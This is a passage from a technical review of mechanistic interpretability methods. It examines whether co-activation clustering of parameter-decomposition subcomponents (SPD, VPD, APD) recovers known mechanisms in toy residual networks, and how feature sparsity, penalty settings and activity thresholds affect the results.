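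SPD's results are less certain here than for the superposition networks. They varied with the random seed, and Bushnaq and colleagues could not explain why the subcomponents in the two-layer network used their neurons slightly too strongly. *SPD paper report*, their online record of the runs, notes many causal importances just above zero in the three-layer network. Counting every value above zero as active would make these subcomponents seem active much more often than they are, so the clustering threshold matters for this network.

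In all of these experiments, Bushnaq and colleagues grouped the subcomponents by eye rather than with an algorithm. They switched on one feature at a time, plotted every subcomponent's causal importance, and reordered the subcomponents so that each feature lined up with the one most important for it, which made the groups visible. This method requires already having a list of the features. SPD's success shows that the right subcomponents are there to be grouped, but not whether an algorithm would group them correctly.

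The shared mechanism also dominates the score in the two-layer network, because its 50 output subcomponents make 1,225 pairs that belong together, while the 100 single-feature mechanisms make only one pair each. A clustering that joined all the output subcomponents but left every input subcomponent on its own would have an ARI of 0.96, despite assembling none of the single-feature mechanisms. It is better to score the input matrices separately when measuring how well those mechanisms are recovered.

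### Decomposing only three of the features

A later method, from *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026), gives a partial check on the input matrix. It decomposes only what a network uses on inputs the researcher chooses. Everything else stays in a catch-all component, which is the original matrix minus the subcomponents. On the chosen inputs, training shrinks the catch-all by whatever amount damages the output most, so the subcomponents have to produce the output without it. On other inputs, the catch-all stays fully on, and training penalizes active subcomponents.

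When aimed at features 5, 10 and 15 of the one-layer residual network, this method recovered exactly three mechanisms in W_in, one per feature. The subcomponents did not activate on other features. Training took about 500 steps, compared with 2,500 for the full decomposition, and worked with as few as five subcomponents per matrix instead of at least 100. The two methods share a definition of causal importance and much of their training objective, so their agreement is more evidence that the result is stable than independent confirmation of it.

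In Vigouroux and Sharkey's pentagon example, the identity layer serves all five features, but it can look like a single-feature mechanism if the data contain only one of them. When they applied the method to feature 2 alone, it returned only a rank-one slice of the identity matrix, which passes on feature 2's direction. When they applied it to features 1, 2 and 3, it returned the whole rank-two matrix.

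### Does the residual network really compute 100 functions?

Elhage and colleagues suggested that networks can compute in superposition as well as store features in it. The residual network looked like an example because it had 100 ReLU functions to compute with only 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues called it "compressed computation" instead, because they suspected that it depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should.

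Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, trace the network's advantage to its random embedding. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions are not exactly at right angles, and their dot product is typically about 0.03 in size. When the transpose of W_E converts the stream into outputs, each output therefore receives its own feature plus a few percent of every other active feature. The correct answers contain no such leakage, so the hidden layer has to cancel it. Its real target is

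y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a 100-by-100 mixing matrix that contains the leaks with their signs reversed. Bhagat and colleagues dropped the embedding and trained a plain 50-neuron network on this target, which let them change M or remove it.

Ignoring a feature gives an average squared error of 1/6 when it is active, so the naive solution, which ignores half of the features, has an error of 1/12, or about 0.083, per feature. The original network reaches about 0.06, but this advantage disappears with M set to zero. Bhagat and colleagues also trained networks with the typical size of M's entries ranging from 0 to 0.08. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the advantage peaks near 0.03. That is almost exactly the size of the leaks in 1,000 dimensions, the width that Braun and colleagues chose because the network beat the naive solution there.

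Bhagat and colleagues tested whether mixing helps only by steering training towards a clever solution that would also work without mixing. They trained a network with mixing and then continued training with M removed. The error immediately rose to the naive level or above. They also found that the neurons' directions lie mostly in the space spanned by the eigenvectors of M with the 50 largest eigenvalues. Weights constructed from M alone, without training, also beat the naive solution but did not match the trained network.

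Adding Mx to the target may make the task easier by cancelling some of the target's linear part. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, so the linear part is (½I + M)x, where I is the identity matrix. For random embeddings of this size, the eigenvalues of M run from roughly −0.7 to 0.5. The negative ones offset the ½, which leaves less to compute in about half of the 100 directions, so the network can use its 50 neurons mainly for the rest. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because Bhagat and colleagues have not fully worked out how the trained network operates.

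In a follow-up, *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) looked for a version of the task that does require computation in superposition. They removed the residual connection, which makes M zero, but the network still learned the naive solution when trained on squared error. Raising errors to the fourth power instead penalizes a few large errors much more than many small ones, so ignoring half of the features is no longer a good strategy. With this loss, the network spread each feature over 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. This network may be a better target for clustering tests that involve shared neurons.

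In the older residual networks, the input subcomponents can still mostly be grouped one per feature, for the same reason as the pentagon's columns. The part of W_in that reads feature 42 has an effect only when feature 42 is active, whatever the hidden layer computes. But the parts can no longer be described as 100 separate ReLU functions, because the part for feature 42 also helps cancel that feature's leaks into the other 99 outputs. A clustering test can therefore use these labels to check which input feature a group responds to, but not whether the group carries out one self-contained function.

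## Does co-activation clustering recover the known mechanisms?

Co-activation clustering recovers the known mechanisms in the residual networks almost perfectly, provided the researcher tells the algorithm how many to look for. The most detailed evidence comes from an experiment at Goodfire in which Mayner kept the decompositions fixed and changed only the affinity.

Mayner used 20 published decompositions of residual networks. Fifteen came from SPD, five each for networks with one, two and three hidden layers, and five came from VPD, all for two-layer networks. Mayner took the correct labels from the subcomponents' weights. Co-activation is computed only from the causal importances, so any match with the labels couldn't arise just from using the same numbers for both.

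Before running the comparison, Mayner registered the prediction that an affinity using Fisher information would match the labels better than co-activation would. Fisher information measures how much a model's output distribution changes when its parameters change slightly. The prediction was reasonable because two features that usually occur together look like a single feature when judged by co-activation alone, but their effects on the output may differ. Researchers had also used Fisher information to decompose networks before. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) mentions a method by Matena and Raffel (2023) that splits parameter space along the principal directions of a Fisher matrix computed for each sample.

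Mayner also decided in advance that the prediction would be refuted if co-activation matched the labels where Fisher did not and had a pair-discrimination AUC of at least 0.60, which would show that it was a working baseline. This AUC is the chance that a random pair of subcomponents that belongs together has a higher affinity than a random pair that doesn't, so 0.5 means the affinity carries no information. Computing it requires no clustering, which makes it possible to tell a bad affinity from a bad grouping.

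### Ten affinities

Three of the ten affinities measure co-activation, one with unthresholded causal importances and two with binary ones. Most of the rest use gradients, which measure how the output changes when a weight changes slightly.

K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, is the easiest of these to write down. Let a be the activations that enter a weight matrix on some input, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to what comes out. K-FAC approximates the Fisher matrix by treating a and g as unrelated. For two subcomponents of the same matrix, uᵢvᵢᵀ and uⱼvⱼᵀ, the similarity then becomes a product:

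(vᵢᵀAvⱼ) × (uᵢᵀGuⱼ)

where A is the average of aaᵀ over the data and G is the average of ggᵀ. The first factor is large when the two subcomponents read similar things from the data, and the second when the things they write have similar effects on the loss. Comparing subcomponents in different layers takes an extension of the same idea. Fisher cosine, the affinity that Mayner expected to win, looks only at the output side.

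The table gives each affinity's average scores over the 20 networks, with K set to the true number of mechanisms for the ARI:

| Affinity | Two subcomponents are similar if | ARI | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous co-activation | their causal importances are high on the same inputs | 0.992 | 0.997 |
| Binary co-activation, 0.1 | their importances exceed 0.1 on the same inputs | 0.976 | 0.997 |
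| Binary co-activation, 0.01 | their importances exceed 0.01 on the same inputs | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Full K-FAC | they read similar things and have similar effects | 0.248 | 0.942 |
| Tangent-field | small changes to them alter the output in similar ways, input by input | 0.211 | 0.870 |
| Conditional Fisher | they have similar effects on the inputs where they are active | 0.096 | 0.658 |
| Shuffled | (control with the grouping information scrambled) | −0.001 | 0.501 |
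| Fisher cosine | they push the output in similar directions | −0.012 | 0.422 |
| Hellinger | their effects have similar distributions | −0.014 | 0.711 |
| Identity-G | (control that ignores output directions) | −0.021 | 0.449 |

The table's descriptions of tangent-field, conditional Fisher and Hellinger are inferred from their names. The first two aren't standard terms. Hellinger distance is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, but it could be used to compare several things here.

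Continuous co-activation outperformed Fisher cosine by 1.004 (95% confidence interval 0.985 to 1.016). Fisher cosine did worse than both co-activation and K-FAC on all 20 networks. This refutes the prediction by Mayner's own rule. Mayner had expected the opposite, so wishful choices in the analysis are unlikely to have produced the result.

Fisher scored slightly below the shuffled control, but both are at chance and the difference has no practical meaning. Fisher may have failed because it leaves out what a subcomponent reads. Mayner had warned beforehand that it would be weak when subcomponents respond to different things but affect the output in similar ways, and a separate set of constructed examples later confirmed this. The residual networks probably come close to this case, because about 100 features have to share about 50 neurons. Two features there differ mostly in the direction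 that their subcomponents read, and K-FAC, which includes this information, did better.

K-FAC has an AUC of 0.942 but an ARI of only 0.248, probably because wrong pairs greatly outnumber right ones. Suppose a network has 200 subcomponents, each with one correct partner and 198 wrong ones. At an AUC of 0.942, about a dozen of the wrong partners will typically score higher than the correct one, so an affinity can rank most pairs correctly and still lead to a poor clustering.

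### Which mechanisms the scores count

Network depth made little difference to co-activation or to Fisher:

| Networks | Continuous co-activation | Fisher cosine |
|---|---|---|
| SPD, one layer | 1.000 | −0.009 |
| SPD, two layers | 1.000 | −0.016 |
| SPD, three layers | 0.999 | −0.016 |
| VPD, two layers | 0.970 | −0.006 |

The one-layer score doesn't measure whether clustering can assemble single-feature mechanisms, because in Bushnaq and colleagues' account of this network, only the shared output matrix has subcomponents to join. If Mayner's labels follow that account, a clustering gets a perfect score by joining the output subcomponents and keeping every other subcomponent separate. The labels probably do follow it, because many of the output subcomponents are important together even when only one feature is active, and co-activation would be unlikely to score 1.000 if the labels assigned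 them to separate features.

The deeper networks are a better test. Joining only the output subcomponents would give an ARI of 0.96 with two layers and 0.89 with three. Co-activation clustering scored well above both, so it must also have joined nearly all of the input subcomponents correctly across layers.

The VPD networks provide the clearest test of single-feature mechanisms, partly by accident. Mayner excluded ten output matrices, two from each network, because they failed a quality check on the alignment of what their subcomponents write. The score of 0.970 therefore covers only the input matrices, where each feature should have one subcomponent in each of two layers. With 100 features, that score corresponds to about 97 correct pairs. Because of the exclusion, the experiment doesn't show whether co-activation groups VPD's output subcomponents correctly. Mayner excluded nothing from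 the SPD networks.

K-FAC had an ARI of 0.800 on these five VPD networks. Since its overall average was 0.248, it must have averaged about 0.06 on the SPD networks. Co-activation therefore led K-FAC by 0.94 on SPD but by 0.17 on VPD. The two groups differed in both the decomposition method and the set of matrices, so we can't tell from this experiment which difference matters.

The output matrices are a plausible cause. Their subcomponents read and write different directions, so K-FAC is unlikely to group them. Bushnaq and colleagues decided that they were one mechanism after seeing that the network needed them together. Co-activation uses the same signal, so the "correct" answer favours it on this part of the task. The lead of 0.17 is probably a fairer estimate of its advantage for single-feature mechanisms, though it comes from only five networks.

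### What happens when K is wrong

Mayner also compared the affinities over a range of cluster counts. Co-activation beat Fisher in 99.6% of these comparisons, so its first place doesn't depend on knowing K. However, its average lead over Fisher fell from 1.00 to 0.48, and its lead over K-FAC fell from 0.74 to 0.29.

Across the range of K, co-activation's ARI was on average 0.47 higher than the shuffled control's. A shuffled affinity should have an ARI of about zero at any K, so co-activation's own ARI must have averaged about 0.47, roughly half of what it reached at the true K.

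Even with a perfect affinity, a drop of this kind is unavoidable when K is wrong. With 100 features of two subcomponents each, the algorithm can recover all the pairs at K = 100 and score 1. At K = 50 it has to merge features, and if it joins the pairs two by two, the ARI is 0.50. At K = 150 it has to split 50 of the pairs, which gives 0.67. The lower average therefore shows how much the near-perfect score depends on knowing K, and is not evidence that co-activation confuses features.

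The range of tasks is also narrow. All 20 networks are versions of the residual network, whose features are independent and, in Bushnaq and colleagues' version, active on only 1% of inputs. Subcomponents that serve different features are then rarely important together, so this is probably close to the easiest case for co-activation. Mayner calculated the confidence intervals by resampling the four groups of networks and the networks within them, so the intervals show how stable the result is among networks of this type, but not whether it carries over to a different task.

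Mayner released the comparison as a shared experiment page, so it has not been peer reviewed. It contains at least one error: Mayner expands VPD as "variational parameter decomposition", but Bushnaq and colleagues, who developed the method, call it "adversarial parameter decomposition". The error does not affect the scores, but it suggests that nobody who knew the method well checked the text closely.

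### Evidence for the full algorithms

Mayner's experiment mainly tests the co-activation signal. There is less evidence about whether the two complete clustering procedures, which must also determine the number of groups, recover known mechanisms.

*Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* reports that spectral clustering of correlated importances "successfully recovers the ground-truth mechanistic structure" of synthetic models with known circuits. The claim appears in the abstract without a score, the number of networks, or the method for choosing K, so we can't tell how close the recovery was. Mayner's results make it believable, because correlation and plain overlap are nearly the same when features are rare, but it adds little independent evidence.

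There is even less evidence for the description-length algorithm. Bushnaq and colleagues say they seldom used clustering in their analysis of a language model because most subcomponents were interpretable without it. Mayner's scores at a fixed K suggest that the algorithm has a good signal to work with, but they don't show whether it would stop merging near the right number of groups.

### A benchmark where co-activation fails

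Mayner also ran a test in which co-activation recovered nothing. It used 27 planted decompositions, so the correct grouping is known by construction. Each has 64 learned components and 40 matched planted pieces, called "atoms". Fisher reached an average ARI of 0.361 at the true K, and K-FAC reached 0.314. Continuous co-activation scored −0.002 and binary co-activation scored −0.001.

Mayner doesn't count this as a success for Fisher, because the co-activation baseline it beat wasn't working. Both forms of co-activation fell short of the required AUC of 0.60, and the binary form scored 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. Mayner regards the benchmark as a diagnostic for one particular recipe and warns against concluding that Fisher works whenever co-activation fails.

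This fairly answers Mayner's original question, which was whether Fisher improves on co-activation where co-activation works, but it is less satisfactory as a defence of co-activation. If we set aside every benchmark on which co-activation performs at chance, it can never fail one. The components did contain information about the correct grouping, since Fisher and K-FAC recovered part of it, but co-activation recovered none of it.

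There are at least two possible reasons. The decomposition may have learned poor causal importances, which better training might fix. Or the planted groups may not differ much in when they are active, in which case no clustering of importances would separate them. Mayner's description of the learned co-activation as uninformative fits either explanation.

The AUC requirement also can't be applied outside synthetic networks, because calculating an AUC requires the correct labels, which are known only for synthetic networks. Clustering a language model's subcomponents produces groups whether the co-activation signal is excellent, as in the residual networks, or worthless, as in the planted ones. Researchers therefore have to test the groups in some other way, as Mayner did on a 67-million-parameter language model, where co-activation again performed best.

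### Grouping by direction

Some parts of a network may belong together even though they are rarely active together. Work on sparse autoencoders shows how this can happen. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. Latents describe what a network represents and are not parts of its weights, but they raise the same grouping problem because it may take several latents to represent one variable.

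In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) grouped latents by the directions they write, without considering when they were active. The test network was a small three-layer transformer that learned to predict sequences from five independent sources. Three were hidden Markov models, which move randomly between three hidden states and emit symbols that partly reveal the current state. The other two were processes whose hidden state is a point on a sphere. Levinson combined the five symbols from each step into one token, giving 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 432 possible tokens.

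To predict well, the transformer has to keep an estimate of each source's hidden state. For a three-state source, the estimate is three probabilities that add up to one, which we can draw as a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state. Several latents may cover different parts of the same triangle, and the aim is to put them in one group.

Levinson did this with k-subspace clustering, which resembles k-means but represents each group by a low-dimensional subspace, such as a plane, instead of a central point. The algorithm assigns each latent to the subspace that best fits its direction. Latents that describe the same triangle should write into the same plane even if their directions differ.

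In the best setting, the algorithm made six groups. Levinson matched each group with the source whose state it predicted best on new data. Five groups each matched a different one of the five sources, and Levinson treated the sixth as noise. R², the share of the variation in a source's true state that its group can predict, averaged 0.61 across the five sources. It was 0.89, 0.72 and 0.31 for the three-state sources and 0.58 and 0.55 for the other two.

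The task was difficult. The transformer predicted the next token correctly only 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for guessing, and several sources shared the same directions in its activations. But an R² of 0.61 isn't comparable to an ARI of 0.61, because R² doesn't penalise a group that predicts one source well but also contains latents belonging to another. Levinson also reports the best result from a search over 13 sparsity levels and several layers. Choosing it presumably required knowing the true sources, much as Mayner's main scores required knowing the true K.

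Clustering by co-activation would probably have worked poorly here. All five sources contribute to every token, so none is a feature that is active on only a few inputs. Latents for the same source can also be active at different times. Levinson shows two latents from one group, one active near the top corner of each triangle and the other near the base. A method that groups latents by shared activity would tend to separate them. Levinson didn't run such a method on the toy network, so this is inferred from how the latents behave.

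Levinson then applied the method to Google's language model Gemma-2-9B, whose true variables are unknown. The main test was whether a position within a fitted triangle, or a similar shape with more corners, predicted the next token better than any single latent in the group. Of the 13 most promising groups, five passed on at least one of two sets of examples, and none of three randomly assembled groups did. A second test pushed the model's activations towards a corner and checked whether the text changed as expected. The best real group scored 0.419, but one of the random groups scored 0.358. Only one group did well on both tests, and Levinson describes the evidence as preliminary.

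## How do the results depend on sparsity?

Clustering by co-activation scored nearly perfectly on networks whose features are each active on about 1% of inputs. How well it would do on other networks depends on three quantities, all of which people call sparsity. Feature probability, p, is how often each feature is active in the data. Sparsity pressure is how strongly the decomposition's training favors using few subcomponents on each input. The activity threshold is the causal importance above which the clustering counts a subcomponent as active. Any of the three may be the reason a table of importances has few active entries.

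### How often features occur

Suppose features are independent and each is active on an input with probability p. When one feature is active, any other feature is also active with probability p. Two perfect subcomponents that serve different features therefore overlap on a fraction p of their active inputs, while two that serve the same feature overlap on all of them. The ratio between these overlaps is 100 to 1 at p = 0.01, but only 2 to 1 at p = 0.5.

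Correlation removes this chance overlap. The two features are active together on a share p² of inputs, which the formula subtracts, so the expected correlation is zero at any p. This correction matters most when some features are much more common than others. If one feature is active on 60% of inputs, every unrelated subcomponent overlaps with it 60% of the time. Without the correction, a true partner that overlaps only half the time, because its learned importances are imperfect, would look like a worse match than the unrelated feature.

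Chance overlap can also make spectral clustering choose the wrong number of groups, K. The following figures come from applying the method to an idealised network with 100 features and two subcomponents per feature, and are not published results. If the affinity is the raw overlap, subcomponents of the same feature have an affinity of 1 and all other pairs have an affinity of p. The Laplacian then has one eigenvalue of 0, 99 of 200p, and 100 of 2 + 198p. The largest-gap rule gives the correct K = 100 only if 2 − 2p is greater than 200p, so p must be below 1/101, or about 0.0099. At p = 0.01, the rule puts the whole network in one group.

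The eigenvectors don't depend on p, so a researcher who supplies K = 100 still gets the right groups however common the features are. If the affinities are correlations, the expected eigenvalues are 100 zeros and 100 twos, so the gap rule also works. Common features are therefore mainly a problem for methods that use raw overlap and also have to estimate the number of groups.

Very rare features cause a different problem, which correlation doesn't solve. With 1,000 inputs and p = 0.001, about 37% of features are never active, so their subcomponents have constant columns and no defined correlation. Another 37% are active exactly once. If two unrelated features are each active only once, and on the same input, no measure of co-activation can distinguish them. Among 100 features, this should happen to 0.7 pairs on average.

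More data solves this problem. Seeing a feature about 100 times takes 100/p inputs, which is 10,000 at p = 0.01 but ten million for a feature that occurs once in 100,000 inputs. A researcher can generate as many inputs as necessary for a synthetic network. In the language-model test, Mayner collected importances on 500,000 tokens, so a subcomponent that is active on one token in 100,000 would be active on about five of them. For a similar reason, when Bushnaq and colleagues labelled VPD's subcomponents from example texts, they labelled only the 10,000 most active, because the rest were active too rarely for reliable labels.

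### When does the description-length rule merge unrelated parts?

The description-length method uses raw overlap and has to decide when to stop merging, and chance overlap can affect both. The calculation below, which is also unpublished, applies the cost function of Bushnaq and colleagues, with the merged group's activity in the merge formula, to 100 independent rank-one parts. Each part serves a different feature, so every merger is wrong.

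With N inputs, each part is active on Np of them, and all the parts together have 100Np activations. Two parts are both active on Np² inputs, and at least one of them is active on Np(2 − p). Putting these numbers into the formula for the change in cost and dividing by Np gives

98 log₂(0.99) + (2 − p) log₂ 99 − 2 log₂ 100 + α[2(2 − p) − 2]

which simplifies to

−1.450 − 6.629p + 2α(1 − p)

The 1.450 is the saving on names because the list of groups is shorter. The 6.629p is the saving on inputs where both parts are active, because the sender now names only one group. The last term is the extra data sent when the transmission includes a matrix the input didn't need.

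At α = 1 the total is 0.550 − 8.629p, which is negative when p exceeds 0.064. Above that threshold, the rule favours a first merger between two unrelated parts. Bushnaq and colleagues' simplified rule for choosing α puts the threshold at 0.23 because it omits the 1.450 term, which offsets almost three-quarters of the rank penalty at small p.

| α | Break-even p, full cost | Break-even p, simplified rule |
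|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.006 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.064 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Merging two parts that are never active together changes the full cost by −1.450 + 2α, so even this merge lowers the cost when α is below about 0.72.

More parts make wrong mergers slightly easier, because the parts' names are longer, so sharing one saves more. At α = 1, the break-even point falls from 0.064 with 100 parts to 0.047 with 1,000 and 0.036 with 10,000.

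Wrong mergers are less favorable when the groups are larger. If both groups have rank r, transmitting unneeded matrices takes r times as many bits, which has the same effect as multiplying α by r. In a network with two subcomponents per feature, correct mergers save far more bits than wrong ones, so the algorithm should make most of the correct ones first. The groups then have rank 2, which raises the break-even p at α = 1 from 0.064 to 0.24. In networks like the 40-in-10 superposition network, each feature has only one subcomponent, so the rank-1 break-even point applies. With 40 parts it is 0.074, not far above that network's p of 0.05.

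A higher α helps prevent wrong mergers but may block correct ones if partners don't overlap perfectly. Among 100 rank-one parts, two partners with 90% overlap merge at any α up to 37, while partners with 50% overlap merge only up to 4.8. Keeping unrelated parts separate requires an α of at least 0.94 at p = 0.05 and 4.8 at p = 0.5. So if partners overlap well, a wide range of α values works even for common features. If they overlap only half the time, no range is left at p = 0.5, because unrelated parts overlap just as much.

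### How hard the decomposition pushes

All of this assumes that each subcomponent is active exactly when its feature is. Whether that holds depends on the sparsity pressure during the decomposition, which APD, SPD and VPD apply in different ways.

For each batch of inputs, APD keeps the components with the largest attributions, up to an average of k per input (the "top-k" quota), and trains those alone to reproduce the output. Braun and colleagues suggest that a natural choice for k is the average number of active features per input, which is the feature probability p times the number of features. A researcher who doubles p would therefore have to double k as well, and nobody knows p or the right k for an unfamiliar network.

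Even in the synthetic networks, Braun and colleagues' final settings did not follow their own suggestion closely:

| Network | Average active features | Top-k | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition, 5 in 2 | 0.25 | 0.211 | 0.84 |
| Superposition, 40 in 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Hand-written trigonometric | 0.2 | 0.222 | 1.11 |
| Residual, one and two layers | 1 | 1.28 | 1.28 |

In the 40-in-10 network, APD recovered the right directions with only one component for every two active features. Active features have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the smaller half contributes only an eighth of the total squared signal. This may explain the result, since a quota that leaves those features out loses little of that signal.

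For the residual networks, Braun and colleagues chose a top-k of 1.28 so that a batch would almost never contain more active features than allowed components. In a batch of 256, features are active 256 times on average, with a standard deviation of 16, and 327 components are allowed. This leaves an average of about 70 places per batch that, in their account of the network, are not needed for any feature. APD filled them by spreading some features over several components. Their explanation assumes batches of 256, but their list of training settings gives 2,048. At the larger batch size, a top-k of 1.1 would have provided about the same protection with roughly a third of the surplus that 1.28 produces.

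Clustering can repair that spreading, but it can't separate two features mixed in one component, a problem that was more common at a top-k of 1. Both problems came partly from letting components have any rank. When Braun and colleagues restricted each component of the two-layer network to rank one in every layer, no component computed two features in full, and a top-k of 1.28 caused almost no spreading. SPD's subcomponents have rank one by design.

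Bushnaq and colleagues call top-k "hyper-sensitive" in the SPD work, but Braun and colleagues say it affects the results of their own method less than the weights of the loss terms do. Both could be right, since a setting can matter less than others and still have a narrow range of good values.

SPD replaces the top-k quota with a penalty on every causal importance above zero, multiplied by a coefficient. An input with three active features can use three subcomponents if their benefit outweighs the penalty, so researchers don't need to know p in advance. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that any coefficient above zero would be enough if inactive mechanisms had no effect on the output and training had no noise. In a real network, inactive mechanisms interfere slightly with the output, so the coefficient has to be large enough for the penalty to outweigh the benefit of removing this interference.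 More active features cause more interference, so the best coefficient may still vary with p, though much less directly than the top-k quota does.

When Bushnaq and colleagues set the sparsity coefficient too high on the one-layer residual network, the importances shrank far below 1. When they set it too low, a single feature made many subcomponents of the input matrix important.

Too little sparsity pressure is a particular problem for clustering because it creates overlap that correlation can't remove. Suppose one subcomponent is important for features a and x, and another for b and x, with p = 0.01. About half of the inputs that activate one also activate the other, and their correlation is also about 0.5. Correlation corrects only for chance overlap, and this overlap comes from the shared feature x. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest a check for too much pressure that doesn't require known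 features. At least some importances should reach 1 on most inputs, and if they don't, the coefficient is probably too high.

The shape of the penalty also matters. SPD penalizes each importance g raised to a power, and for the residual networks that power was 2, which makes small importances almost free. A simplified case shows the consequence. Suppose removing a subcomponent completely adds an error e, and removing part of it adds an error proportional to the square of the amount removed. Averaged over SPD's random multipliers, which lie between g and 1, the error is e(1 − g)²/3. If the penalty is λg², where λ is the coefficient, the total is lowest at

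g = e / (e + 3λ)

This is positive whenever e is positive. By contrast, with a penalty of λg, g stays at exactly zero unless e is more than 1.5λ. The squared penalty therefore tends to leave small importances wherever a subcomponent causes a little interference. The formula also reproduces the fall in importances that Bushnaq and colleagues saw at high coefficients, since a larger λ lowers every g.

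VPD keeps the penalty on importance, but Bushnaq and colleagues lower its power from 2 to 0.4 during training. By the end, an importance of 0.02 is penalized about a fifth as much as an importance of 1. They still describe the penalty's coefficient as "typically one of the most sensitive hyperparameters", with the same two failures as in SPD. If it is too low, too many subcomponents are active, and if it is too high, the decomposition collapses and gives poor outputs. Researchers therefore still need to tune the coefficient, although a poor choice does less harm than in top-k.

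VPD's extra penalty on frequently needed subcomponents is proportional to s log₂(1 + s), where s is the subcomponent's total importance over the batch, with each value raised to the same power. The penalty grows faster than s, so it is about 15% larger for one subcomponent with a total of 200 than for two with totals of 100 combined. Separating a mixture of two features therefore reduces the penalty. If this penalty is too weak, VPD tends to produce fewer subcomponents, each serving several features. Strengthening it adds to the overall sparsity pressure, so the main coefficient may need to be smaller.

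### Where to draw the line between active and inactive

Small leftover importances do little harm unless a threshold counts them as full activations. In Mayner's comparison, binary co-activation had an average ARI of 0.761 at a threshold of 0.01, compared with 0.976 at 0.1.

Mayner doesn't explain the gap, but leftovers probably cause it. Suppose two partners serve a feature with p = 0.01, and each also has a leftover importance of 0.02 on 30% of the other inputs, independently of its partner. At a threshold of 0.1, both columns are correct and their correlation is 1. At 0.01, each subcomponent counts as active on 31% of inputs, nearly all of them spurious, and the correlation drops to 0.02. Without a threshold, the correlation is 0.99, because a leftover of 0.02 counts as 0.02 instead of 1.

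Rare features suffer much more from this than common ones, because a few spurious activations easily outnumber their real ones:

| Other inputs with a leftover above the threshold | Correlation between partners, p = 0.01 | Correlation between partners, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1% | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.02 | 0.32 |

A low threshold can also make rare features behave like common ones, because the description-length rule depends on how often parts seem active rather than on how often their features occur. If a part's feature has p = 0.01 and the part has leftovers on 10% of the inputs without that feature, it seems active on 11% of all inputs. That is above the break-even point of 6.4% for 100 rank-one parts at α = 1, so the rule would start merging unrelated parts even though their features are very sparse.

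The loss in ARI at the 0.01 threshold probably didn't affect all of Mayner's networks equally. The average difference from unthresholded importances was −0.231, with a 95% interval from −0.677 to exactly zero. The interval comes from resampling the four groups of networks, and its width is consistent with a loss almost entirely in one group, whose ARI would have dropped by about 0.93. About 5% of resamples would include that group at least three times out of four, giving an average loss of 0.69 or more, and 32% would leave it out and show no loss. If two groups had shared the loss equally, the lower end of the interval should have been near −0.46.

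Mayner reports the threshold scores only as averages over all the networks, so this is a guess, and so is which group it is. The most obvious candidates are the three-layer SPD networks, which have many importances just above zero. Bushnaq and colleagues trained that decomposition with half the penalty coefficient λ they used for one and two layers, and by the formula above, halving λ roughly doubles small leftovers. The VPD networks are also possible, since the warning about tiny, meaningless activations comes from the VPD work.

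The simple remedy is to raise the threshold, but if the sparsity pressure is so high that real importances fall far below 1, a high threshold may remove some of them along with the leftovers. Spectral clustering can use the continuous values directly, which avoids choosing a threshold. The description-length method can't use them because it counts whole activations.

To count how many subcomponents are in use, Bushnaq and colleagues rank them by average importance and plot the result on a logarithmic scale, rather than applying a cutoff to individual activations. The plot typically shows a sharp drop between the subcomponents in use and the rest. It can help decide which subcomponents to leave out before clustering, but it wouldn't show where to set the threshold for a single input.

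### Experiments that vary feature probability

One could test the break-even points predicted above by training the same kind of network at several values of p, decomposing each one and comparing the clusterings. Neither Braun and colleagues (APD) nor Bushnaq and colleagues (SPD) ran this experiment. Both groups used p = 0.05 for the superposition networks and p = 0.01 for the residual ones. Those networks also differ in task and architecture, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of p.

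Braun and colleagues suspected that the residual network's own solution depends less on sparsity than computation in superposition should. They tried to test this, but the experiments were more complicated than expected, and they left the question open.

Changing p changes the network as well as the overlap between its parts, which is part of the difficulty. With dense features, the five-feature network of Elhage and colleagues stored only two of them, so there were fewer mechanisms to find. Frequency also isn't the only thing that shapes the network. Huang and Hahn (2026), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, argue that superposition depends more fundamentally on features not being active at the same time. They trained a network to store 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features were in two groups of 20, with at most one active per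 group, and each was active with probability 0.0375. The network overlapped features within a group but kept the two groups at right angles. If the features had been independent with the same probability, training would not have favored separating the groups.

APD and SPD both decomposed networks using data with the same distribution as the training data. A researcher could instead hold the network fixed and change p only in the decomposition data. This would keep the mechanisms the same, as long as the network still worked on the denser inputs. The researcher would also need to retune the sparsity penalty at each p, since otherwise a drop in ARI could come from poor causal importances instead of chance overlap.

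Keeping an existing decomposition and recomputing its importances on denser inputs would take less compute. But SPD predicts each importance with a small network, trained at the original p, whose only input is how strongly the data matches that subcomponent's reading direction. With many more features active at once, interference could change those values, and the predictions might no longer show which subcomponents the decomposed network depends on.

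## Can neurons be clustered in the same way?

Neurons are already separate units, so clustering them doesn't require a decomposition first. A researcher can record every neuron's activation on a set of inputs, correlate each pair, and group the neurons whose activations rise and fall together. This can work when each neuron serves one feature. It fails under superposition, because each neuron then serves several features but can belong to only one group.

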